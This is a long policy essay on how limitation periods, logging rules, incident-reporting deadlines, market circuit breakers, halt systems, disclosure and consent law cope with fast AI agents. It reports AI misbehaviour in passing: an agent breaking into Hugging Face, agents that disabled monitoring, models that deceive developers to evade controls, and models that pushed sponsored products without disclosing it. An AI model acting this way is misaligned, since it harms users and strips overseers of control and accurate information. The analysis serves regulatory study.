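These claims failed because nobody noticed the pattern for six years. It went unnoticed for that long because the amounts were small, the label was misleading and the deductions were spread over many accounts, all of which a patient human embezzler could also arrange. The agent's speed alone did not defeat the claims, since all 200,000 deductions would have been within every time limit if somebody had noticed the pattern in 2028.

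Speed affects how many violations are too old to punish. A clerk who makes 100 such deductions every working day needs about eight years to reach 200,000. If somebody notices after six years, the clerk has made 150,000, and the SEC can still seek penalties for the 125,000 from the last five years. The agent made all its deductions in one night, so the penalty claims all expire together. The five-year period therefore still allows penalties for violations that are discovered quickly, but rules them out for a single burst that stays hidden for more than five years.

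Courts can sometimes pause a limitation period when a defendant takes extra steps to hide a wrong. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Gabelli* whether the government can rely on this rule in penalty cases, because the SEC had dropped the argument. Deleting logs on a routine 90-day schedule probably would not count as concealment if the firm chose the schedule before the deductions happened, but deleting them after an employee had raised the alarm might well count.

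The firm may also prefer not to investigate. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability can discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. A limitation period that runs from the act probably strengthens this effect for companies that use agents, because a manager who suspects a problem can wait for the deadline to pass instead of investigating.

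### Short-lived logs and permanent ones

Few rules require companies to keep an agent's logs for as long as somebody can sue over what it did. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs for at least six months, a small fraction of most limitation periods. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not ordinary fee calculations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that legislators have postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), the logging duties for AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

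A log can also be incomplete from the start. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery describes how engineers decide, months or years before any dispute, whether to record every request or one in 100, whether to store the full prompt, and whether to note which version of the model answered. If the investment firm had logged one deduction in 100, it would have records of about 2,000 of the 200,000. Those would be plenty to show the pattern, but 99 out of 100 clients would find nothing in the log about their own account.

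A company could store the whole night's log for ten years for a few dollars, since at five kilobytes per deduction it would fill one gigabyte. But European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and a company that expects lawsuits may prefer to have fewer records to hand over.

The European Union directive gives companies a reason to keep records by making missing evidence count against them. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive's preamble extends this presumption to products that lack a legally required logging function. The defendant can try to prove otherwise. The directive would not help clients who were each missing $12, because it does not cover purely financial losses. American courts can also hold lost electronic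 records against a company, but normally only if it should have foreseen the lawsuit when it lost them.

Complete, durable logs would weaken one of the main reasons for time limits, which is that evidence deteriorates. Ochoa and Wistrich find it tempting to allow more time for claims that rest on documents, but warn that it is risky to generalise without data about which claims do. An old log can also become harder to interpret. For example, if the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun it to see why it labelled the deductions as it did.

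The other reasons for a limit would remain. People who invested in the firm or took jobs there after 2027 would still need to know what it might owe. Ochoa and Wistrich point out that although a corporation has no peace of mind to protect, its managers and employees do. That is presumably also true of a company that runs agents, though fewer of its staff may have done anything to worry about.

### What hidden injuries taught the law

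Legislators have dealt with long-hidden harm before. From the 1940s to the 1970s, doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their children developed cancers and other reproductive injuries many years later, when the time for suing had passed. Eggen describes how American states responded to cases like these by adopting discovery rules for illnesses that take years to appear. But many states kept statutes of repose that can bar the same claims.

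Marchant (2019), in *Unjust Timing Limitations in Genetic Malpractice Cases*, describes a South Carolina lawsuit over a genetic testing laboratory that classified a child's mutation as of unknown significance. The child did not receive the right treatment and died. The mother had no reasonable way to learn of the alleged mistake until much later, and she sued more than eight years after it. The state's supreme court ruled that such a laboratory counts as a health care provider, so a six-year statute of repose might apply. The case was still pending when Marchant wrote.

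Marchant also acknowledges a difficulty for the laboratories. They report many mutations whose meaning nobody yet knows, and jurors who have learned what a mutation does may think the laboratory should have known it too. Companies that use AI agents could face the same difficulty, because good practice in supervising agents is changing quickly. A jury in 2033 might find it hard to judge a firm by what was reasonable in 2027.

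Long exposure to liability costs companies money even if nobody sues. Ochoa and Wistrich cite an estimate that the injury came more than ten years after the sale in about a tenth of reported product liability cases. Insurers find such late claims hard to predict and charge more to cover them, so some companies go without insurance, which leaves their victims worse off. Ochoa and Wistrich think time limits probably affect premiums much less than liability rules do.

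Eggen would exempt slow-developing illnesses from statutes of repose. A federal statute that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Gabelli* offers a compromise. It gives the government six years from when it knew or should have known the facts, but never more than ten years from the act. Under that rule, the SEC would have had until March 2037 to seek a penalty against the investment firm, and the firm would have faced up to ten years of uncertainty instead of five.

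More time to sue would help the firm's clients less than it helped the children whose mothers took DES. A person with cancer eventually sees a doctor, but a client missing $12 may never have a reason to check. Someone would still have to compare the accounts before the ten years ran out, and proving what the firm knew would probably still require logs that it deleted in the first summer.

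## Reporting deadlines, waiting periods and emergency halts

Limitation periods run for years after a wrong, but other safeguards work within hours or days, giving people time to step in before harm starts or while it is still going on. European law gives a company 72 hours to tell its regulator about a leak of personal data. Companies planning a large merger in America must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. A judge can order somebody to stop immediately and hear the full argument later. When an American bank is failing, the authorities prefer to close it on a Friday evening so they can find a buyer over the weekend and reopen it on Monday. All of these safeguards rely on little irreversible harm happening before the time runs out.

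### Harm per hour

A simple model tests that assumption. If a violation does *h* units of harm an hour and continues for *t* hours before somebody stops it, the total harm is

*H* = *h* × *t*

Suppose an insurer's clerk starts sending medical files to the wrong addresses at ten an hour, and her supervisor takes six hours to notice and stop her. She will have sent 60 files, while an AI agent sending 10,000 an hour would have sent 60,000 in the same time. To limit the agent to 60 files, the supervisor would have to stop it in about 22 seconds.

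The formula overstates the harm when there is little left to damage. If the insurer has only 20,000 customers, the agent finishes in two hours, and the harm is the same whether a supervisor reacts in six hours or six weeks. The formula understates the harm if the agent makes copies of itself, because *h* then grows. It also does not account for repair. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical file to a stranger.

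A waiting period protects against fast action better than a reporting deadline does because the law forbids the act until the period ends. Two companies' agents could negotiate a merger in an afternoon, but the companies would still have to wait 30 days. The merger can then go ahead unless the government has asked for more information or gone to court, so a large number of deals could weaken this safeguard. If agents made mergers so cheap to prepare that officials received ten times as many notices, the same staff would have a tenth of the time to review each one.

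Court orders have no fixed waiting period. In an emergency, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. But somebody must first notice the harm, find a defendant and persuade the judge that money could not repair the damage. California went to court four months after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. A court order binds only people and companies, so it stops an agent only if the person or company it acts for can stop it.

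### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. *Section 1422. Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's law does not define discovery, so a developer could argue that the 15 days begin only after an internal investigation.

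In both states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline does not apply to an attack that only steals money from bank accounts, however fast it spreads.

If an incident causes $10,000 of harm an hour until the state hears of it, the harm after discovery comes to $3.6 million under a 15-day deadline and $720,000 under New York's 72-hour deadline, a reduction of 80 per cent. But neither deadline covers the time before the developer notices the incident. If that took 30 days, New York's deadline would shorten the whole delay from 45 days to 33, a reduction of only 27 per cent.

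The reporting deadlines may also start running too late to prevent much harm. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420. Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's list is the same in substance. Three require harm to have happened already. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion as in the Illinois audit law. The fourth can apply before anybody is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

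The agent that broke into Hugging Face spent about two and a half days there. Even if a 72-hour clock had started with its first action, the agent could have finished before a report was due. The break-in apparently injured nobody, so a developer in that position would probably have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the statutes describe.

Neither law's reporting section allows the office that receives a report to order a developer to switch off a model. The office must review the report and may pass it on to other authorities, which could help them prepare for the next incident.

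The first report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. A company's own agents could draft this report in minutes, so the 72 hours mainly give managers and lawyers time to work out what happened. That time has some value, because without it developers might report every unexplained alarm, and the office receiving the reports would struggle to find the serious ones.

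Legislators have not moved consistently towards shorter deadlines. According to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed lengthening New York's deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. The final version kept the 72 hours, and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists this among the act's marked departures from California's law. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed lengthening the deadline for reporting personal data leaks from 72 hours to 96.

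### The Flash Crash

Stock markets have the longest experience with actors too fast for people to supervise. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, described the events to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. The Dow Jones index of large companies was down 3.9 per cent for the day at 2.42 p.m. and 9.2 per cent five minutes later. It then regained 543 points, more than half of its loss, in about a minute and a half. Some shares moved much further. One opened above $40, sold for a penny and ended the day above $40.

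The exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a larger fall. The New York Stock Exchange also had a "speed bump", which slowed trading in a falling share so that a human dealer could look for buyers. Other exchanges kept trading automatically. Schapiro reported that people disagreed about whether the speed bump had attracted buyers or merely sent orders elsewhere.

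In a joint report that September, staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, traced much of the selling to one large investor's automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. As other automated traders rapidly bought and resold the same contracts, volume rose and the program sold faster. Prosecutors later said that Navinder Sarao's spoofing also contributed, but researchers still dispute how much.

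At 2.45 p.m., software at the futures exchange in Chicago detected that waiting orders could push the price down sharply and paused trading for five seconds. No official could have discussed and ordered a halt in that time. The futures price began to recover when trading resumed, although many shares continued to fall for several minutes.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3.00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before that period. They cancelled trades in 326 securities. An investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price could not have the sale cancelled, and could not have known the cutoff in advance. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling such trades, in an order published in the Federal Register (2010).

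### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted its market access rule. It requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. The rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of American share trading, made an error that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error.

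Knight had been installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. New customer orders reactivated it when trading opened at 9.30 a.m. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest. The server turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

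Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit almost as soon as the market opened. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. But exceeding the limit did not block further orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as warnings and nobody acted on them.

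The technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to make the same error. Knight had no instructions telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The problem was noticed very quickly, but deciding what to do about it took most of 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute.

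The measures introduced after the Flash Crash helped other investors more than they helped Knight. In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro credited the new circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically after a sharp price movement, and the clearer rules on cancelling trades. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, so nearly all of Knight's mistaken trades stood.

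The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. In 2011, Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had not considered what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned. Knight had a warning that October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether others could fail in a similar way.

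### Market safeguards in 2026

Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes halts that apply to trading on and off exchanges. If the market falls 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes. If it falls 20 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Separate limits apply to each share when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, during the first weeks of the pandemic, and exchanges made them permanent in 2022.

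A halt can also encourage selling, because traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market fell 7 per cent on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the scheme. AI agents that constantly calculate how close the market is to a halt might sell sooner than people do. Wider gaps between thresholds, as in America, probably make such selling less likely.

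Trading halts do not identify who caused the trouble. After the Flash Crash, when more than 17 million trades took place in one hour, investigators had to gather data from many exchanges and firms. The SEC responded in 2012 with Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record of orders and trades in American shares and options. Firms generally send their data by the next morning, so the record can help investigators identify who caused a crash but arrives too late to help stop it.

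Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC now wants to abolish the rule but keep the audit trail. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations. They and brokers would continue to report much the same data. Congress would pay for the system instead of the industry, so it would depend on annual budget decisions. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

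These safeguards work partly because a halt can reach every place where a share trades, and because orders enter through registered brokers, whom the SEC can identify and require to install limits. Exchanges can also cancel a trade before it is complete, since ownership and money change hands later (three business days after the trade in 2010, and one since May 2024). An AI agent trading American shares has to use the same brokers and exchanges as Knight's software did, so the safeguards also work against its most extreme errors. They do so mainly because regulators stopped relying on people to react.

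### Banks that fail before the weekend

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make financial crises faster and more severe. When a shock hits, a bank's or investor's AI system has to predict whether others will stay or flee. If it expects them to stay, it may stay too, and could even calm the market by buying. If it expects them to flee, it does best to flee first. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that used to unfold over days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

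Bank runs were already speeding up without AI agents. Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion of deposits over ten days in September 2008. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, and the bank expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day. Officials closed it on Friday morning instead of waiting until the evening. They still used the weekend to work out a response, and announced on Sunday that they would protect all its depositors.

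A weekend protects a bank from a run only if depositors cannot move money out during it. Silicon Valley Bank had about $173 billion of deposits at the end of 2022. If depositors had kept withdrawing $4 billion an hour, about Thursday's rate over a ten-hour day, the deposits would have been gone in 43 hours, well before Monday morning. Fedwire, which carries most large American payments, closes from Friday evening until Sunday evening. But the instant-payment network RTP never closes, and since February 2025 has allowed payments of up to $10 million each. Banks in the euro area must now offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour, every day.

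AI agents that can make instant payments weaken the weekend's protection against bank runs, but they have not yet removed it. At three on a Saturday morning, a company's treasurer is probably asleep, but an agent managing the company's cash could respond to a rumour about its bank by moving out $200 million in 20 instant payments. Banks can limit such withdrawals by setting their own lower payment limits, and a small depositor's agent may leave the money in place because deposit insurance covers it.

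Trading halts like those in the stock market are harder to apply to bank withdrawals. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a company that cannot reach its account for several days may miss its payroll. Withdrawals also do less damage if the bank can replace the money by borrowing from a central bank against good collateral. Silicon Valley Bank had prepared to borrow far less from the Federal Reserve than it needed. Danielsson and Uthemann have suggested lending facilities that respond automatically under preset rules, because officials deciding case by case may be too slow. Such rules would need limits, or a badly run bank's agents could learn to trigger the loans.

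### Software flaws and the time to fix them

When researchers find a security flaw, they usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that does this research, normally allows 90 days. This works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If the chance that an attacker finds it independently is 1 per cent a month, the chance over three months is about 3 per cent. If many attackers' agents search the same software and the chance rises to 1 per cent a day, the chance over 90 days is about 60 per cent.

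A second period begins when the maker releases the patch, because users still have to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. If they need *E* days to build an attack and a company needs *P* days to install the patch, the company is exposed for *P* − *E* days, or not at all if *E* is larger. A company that takes 14 days is not exposed if attackers take 30, but it is exposed for nine days if they take five and for 13 days if they take one.

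Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI agents can shorten it further. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given their public descriptions, but 7 per cent without. The difference suggests that publishing a description, which defenders need, also gives attackers most of what they need. The sample was small, but models have become far more capable since.

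Once attackers take a day or less to exploit a new flaw, getting faster gains them little, and the company's exposure depends almost entirely on its own patching. A 2021 directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. It also let CISA set shorter deadlines for grave risks, and in July 2025 agencies got one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's networking equipment. AI agents can help by writing and testing patches, but hurried updates can also cause damage. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

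The stock market's solution mostly does not work for software flaws. Nobody can pause every attacker while users install a patch, attackers do not act through registered brokers, and no authority can reverse the theft of a file. A cloud service comes closest, because one company can patch it for all its customers at once or shut it down for an hour. When millions of people have to update software themselves, a grace period of several weeks does not protect them from attackers who need only a day to exploit a flaw.

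### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At its average rate of nearly three actions a minute, the agent that broke into Hugging Face would have taken about two more actions in that time, while software trading at Knight's average rate would have made about 52,000 more trades. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough therefore depends on what the agent is doing.

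The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order to halt. An agent that works unnoticed for two days has done two days of harm before anyone gives that order, and OpenAI's own agents have been able to disable monitoring. Stopping the model's output does not recall messages the agent has already sent, and it might not end programs the agent has started on somebody else's computer. OpenAI also cannot use its system to stop an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

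A company can halt an agent sooner by letting separate software give the order. The five-second pause in Chicago worked this way, and Knight's $2 million limit could have done so if Knight had connected it to its order system. Once the software had stopped the harm, staff would decide whether to restart the agent. The main drawback is false alarms. An hour's pause does little harm if the agent drafts advertisements, but an agent that orders medicines for a hospital needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over.

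## Disclosure, consent and human sign-off

An automatic halt can stop an agent in seconds, but a person usually has to decide whether it may start again. Several older safeguards also depend on a person reading something, understanding it and then making a decision. Lenders must tell borrowers the interest rate, customers must agree to a contract's terms, and chief executives must sign their companies' accounts. AI agents can now do the reading, the writing or both. They may read more thoroughly than people, so they could strengthen some of these safeguards.

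### Disclosures that few people read

A disclosure rule requires one party to give standard information to another, so that the recipient can choose better. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. American disclosure rules apply to payday lenders, hospitals, art dealers, dog breeders and many others.

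Disclosure rules assume that the seller will state the important facts plainly, even if that loses a sale. They also assume that the buyer has time to read the facts before she chooses, and that she will read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that too many things have to go right. The lawmaker may ask for the wrong facts, the seller may bury them, and the buyer may ignore them because she sees such documents all the time. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "cannot be fixed". A review of the book in The Regulatory Review objects that disclosure often does seem to work. Both could be right about different documents, since a hygiene grade in a restaurant window takes a second to read and a software licence can take an hour.

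Almost nobody reads software licences. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence. Most of those read only a small part of it.

### What a patient reader can do

An agent can read every licence. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) tested an early version of this idea by having GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise companies' reports to investors. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and better explained how share prices reacted. A shopper's agent could read 50 mobile phone contracts and tell her which ones let the company raise the price mid-contract.

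Agents that read contracts can also help people who don't use one. Suppose a seller earns $20 on each sale and could earn $3 more by adding a harsh cancellation fee, but anyone who reads the terms and finds the fee shops elsewhere. If a share *s* of shoppers read the terms, the seller earns 23(1 − *s*) dollars per shopper with the fee and $20 without it, so the fee raises its earnings only if *s* is below 3/23, or about 13 per cent. When two shoppers in 1,000 read the terms, the seller adds the fee. If one shopper in seven sends an agent that reads everything, the seller earns more by leaving the fee out, which benefits all its customers. Economists call such readers an informed minority. But the seller could avoid losing their business by showing the harsh terms only to visitors who appear to be human.

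The agent must also understand what it reads. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT's forecasts of company earnings and found that its reasoning about numbers varied substantially across contexts. The paper suggests that investors' main difficulty may shift from processing information to judging a model's interpretation of it. Similarly, a shopper who cannot understand a contract may be no better at checking her agent's summary of it.

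### Labels that stop at the agent

Advertising rules depend on the person who sees an advertisement also seeing its label. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires each advertisement on an online platform to show that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it is shown and why the user is seeing it. When an AI agent requests products from a shopping service, the agent receives the label as text and may not mention it to the user.

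Advertisements served to AI agents often have no label. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In November 2026 they found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 openly accessible addresses, so the practice is still rare. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected from 226 services, only 9.3 per cent had an explicit label, and 42 per cent had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name. About two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Many of the services changed their advertisements to suit the request, for example when the wording showed an intention to buy, but did not change the disclosure.

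Many of these advertisements were links that pay the service a commission. Some of the products might have appeared in the results anyway, so a missing label does not prove that money changed the recommendation. But sellers whose customers shop through AI agents may gain by leaving the label off. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a mock online store and found that a "sponsored" tag made them less likely to choose a product.

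Pouryousef and colleagues propose that services label each paid item in a separate data field, and that the user's app display this label whatever the model writes. Users would then see the label again. The proposal still relies on the service to declare the payment, although an app could check for commission codes in the links. It also doesn't help a user whose agent completes the purchase without showing her the options.

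### Divided loyalty

The company that supplies the agent may also earn money from sellers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how this could affect recommendations. They suggested to 23 language models, acting as flight-booking assistants, that they favour certain airlines. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

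A model that usually favours the cheaper flight may still fail to disclose sponsorship. In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. When Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

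Users can partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. Asking for the table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open-weight models and from 53 per cent to zero in the OpenAI models. This works for a user who suspects a bias and has something to compare. Maier and colleagues expect it to help less when the sponsored product is harmful. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials in which the operator had asked them to and the user described financial distress.

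Such promotion can change what people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. Many more people chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. The experiments did not show that people valued the promoted books less, at least when they chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar, so it is unclear how much the persuasion harmed participants.

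A human agent who secretly took commissions from sellers would breach her duty of loyalty to her principal. The law is less clear about a developer that builds a preference for such sellers into an AI agent. According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after the user has taken it on, and she would adapt the duty of loyalty to account for them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers already owe users such a duty, and breach it when they put keeping users engaged ahead of the users' interests, even if nobody is harmed. On this view, users would not have to prove that a particular answer hurt them, but they would still have to find out how the developer had configured the agent, which they normally cannot see.

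### Writing for machine readers

Companies were adapting their disclosures to software well before AI agents could shop. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 a year to about 165 million between 2003 and 2016. Companies that expected more of these downloads published reports that software could process more easily, for example with tables that were simpler to separate from text. Trading in their shares also began sooner after publication, so in these respects disclosure was working better.

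The companies also changed their wording. In 2011, the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and investors began using it in software that scores a report's tone. After that, companies with many automated readers cut back on the listed words but did not similarly avoid words from an older Harvard list made for general English. If they had done this only because business was going well, they would probably have used fewer words from both lists. A later version of the study, which Cao summarises, also uses the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model from Google, to support the conclusion that companies were writing for machines.

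Cao and colleagues do not show that these companies lied. A company can report the same loss in words that are not on the list, and a modern language model is much harder to fool than a program that counts words. But sellers now have better tools too. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents, without changing the products. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping.

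Shopping agents have other weaknesses that sellers can exploit. GPT-4.1 preferred products in the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two, and telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a regulator's test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models and found that cues such as ratings often swayed the models three to ten times as much as they swayed people. Some of this influence is reasonable, since the higher-rated of two similar products is usually the better choice, but it also makes fake ratings more valuable to sellers. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) found that website designs meant to steer people also influence a newer kind of agent that picks from a list of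 options without generating text.

Companies can respond to machine readers by disclosing less. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues argue that investors who get a wrong answer from a chatbot may not realise that the company never published the right one. This makes it easier for a company to withhold mediocre news. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, investors processed information faster, but companies whose disclosures were more exposed to AI processing voluntarily disclosed less. Bertomeu and colleagues found no evidence that the quality of information improved overall. If companies volunteer less information, legal duties to disclose become more important.

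AI may also make required disclosures blander. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports a study of more than five million sentences in which American companies described their risks between 2019 and 2024. Sentences the researchers classified as AI-generated became 38 per cent more common after ChatGPT's launch. Risk sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but investors seemed to learn less from those sections. The classification probably also picks up bland human prose, because it labelled some sentences from before ChatGPT existed as AI-generated. Investors may also have learned less because companies with little to say use AI more.

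If a company's AI agent answers investors individually, different investors may receive different information. *Agentic AI, Corporate Communication, and Market Integrity* (2026) warns of this but considers existing disclosure law adequate if regulators clarify what they expect of AI communication. That conclusion is plausible for publicly traded companies, because they are already legally responsible for their statements and can keep a copy of every answer.

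### Consent that a person never gives

Contract law assumes that the seller gives fair notice of its terms, that the buyer has a chance to read them before agreeing, and that she knows she is agreeing to something. It does not usually require her to read them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew what the software was doing or reviewed the terms.

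An agent can commit its user to terms she never had a chance to refuse. If the agent checks the terms against her wishes, she is better protected than when she clicked "I agree" without reading. If it accepts any terms, her consent to the individual contract does not protect her, and her only real decision was to authorise the agent.

That decision can be vague. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks when the agent should come back for her consent. If it places 300 orders and asks about each one, she will probably start approving them without looking. If it never asks, she may find she has agreed to an exclusive supply contract or a personal guarantee.

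In 2026 the US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that covers the initial permission users give to AI agents. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require this permission to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable, and agents to keep records of what they do. The limit on scope is probably the most useful part. A person can understand "spend up to $200 on train tickets this month" in one reading, and a seller's software could check it before accepting an order. The right to revoke permission helps only with orders the agent has not yet placed.

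General permission is less suitable where the law is meant to make a person consider a particular risk. European data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, so telling an agent to accept whatever seems sensible probably would not be enough. A patient's agent could explain the risks of an operation, but the patient would still have to decide whether to have it.

### Approval by a responsible person

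Sign-off depends on the people or systems preparing a decision to show the reviewer what she needs to see. She must also be able to recognise a mistake and be free to refuse, and decisions must arrive slowly enough for her to check them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

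These duties, like the Act's logging duties, will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents, because the Act does not automatically treat an agent as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that people deploy specifically to work autonomously.

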